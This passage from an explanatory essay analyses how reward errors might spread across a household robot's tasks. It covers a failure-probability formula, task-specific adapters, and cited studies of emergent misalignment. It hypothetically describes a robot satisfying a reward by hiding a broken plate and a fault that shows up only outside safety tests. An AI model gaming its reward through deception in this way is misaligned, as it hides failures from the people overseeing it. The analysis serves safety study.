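The remaining effect in the last row is reassuringly small, though the cue still raised the rate about tenfold. In the household robot, an error from the laundry reward might show up only when cloth is nearby. A safety test in an empty kitchen would miss it, and the robot might then pull too hard while changing the sheets on an occupied bed.

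### What the spread does to 20 separate rewards

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a wrong reward harms only its own task. Suppose instead that each of $n$ rewards is wrong with probability $r$, and that an error in one makes any other given task fail with probability $\tau$. A task then fails with probability

$$1 - (1-r)(1-r\tau)^{n-1}$$

With 20 tasks and $r$ at 1%, the expected number of failed tasks is 0.2 if errors never spread and 2.0 if they spread half the time. If errors always spread, a single wrong reward makes all 20 tasks fail. The chance of this is 18.2%, compared with 1% for the shared force limit in the earlier example. Using separate rewards on one network can therefore create as many chances for error as separate designs do, while letting one error make every task fail, as in a shared design.

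For most household errors, $\tau$ is probably much lower than one half. A force threshold copied from the wrong table implies no bad intent, and the experiments with requested code and inoculation prompts suggest that such errors spread less through a model's character. They can still spread through ordinary shared features, as in the shirt example. A reward that the robot can satisfy by hiding a broken plate is more worrying, because it rewards deception. These experiments all used language models, so they give only indirect evidence about robot controllers built on such models.

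### Separate networks and adapters

Giving each task its own network would prevent an update for one from changing another, but each network would have to learn everything from its own data. An adapter is a cheaper compromise. It leaves the pretrained weights $W$ frozen and adds a small trainable part for each task, so that a layer of the network computes

$$(W + B_iA_i)\,x$$

for task $i$. Training on laundry changes only the laundry adapter, $B_iA_i$. If the robot switches to a different adapter when it helps its owner, the laundry error can't follow. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the smallest such adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in $W$.

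Even a small adapter can be unsafe. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a single adapter of the smallest kind was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained all their open models through adapters, but they tested each model with its adapter attached, so their results show only how far an error spreads within one adapter. The conclusion that separate adapters are protected from each other's errors comes from the formula, not from those tests.

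*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) comes closer to the proposed design. It trains separate modules for different alignment goals over a frozen language model, to stop them interfering with one another. But it doesn't test whether the modules confine emergent misalignment. It also combines their outputs in the final answer, so a fault in one module could still affect many answers.

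A household robot would face a similar difficulty, because its tasks overlap. If the owner falls while the robot is folding laundry, it has to switch adapters before it touches her. The part that decides when to switch serves all 20 tasks, so an error there could bring the laundry adapter's faults into any of the others.
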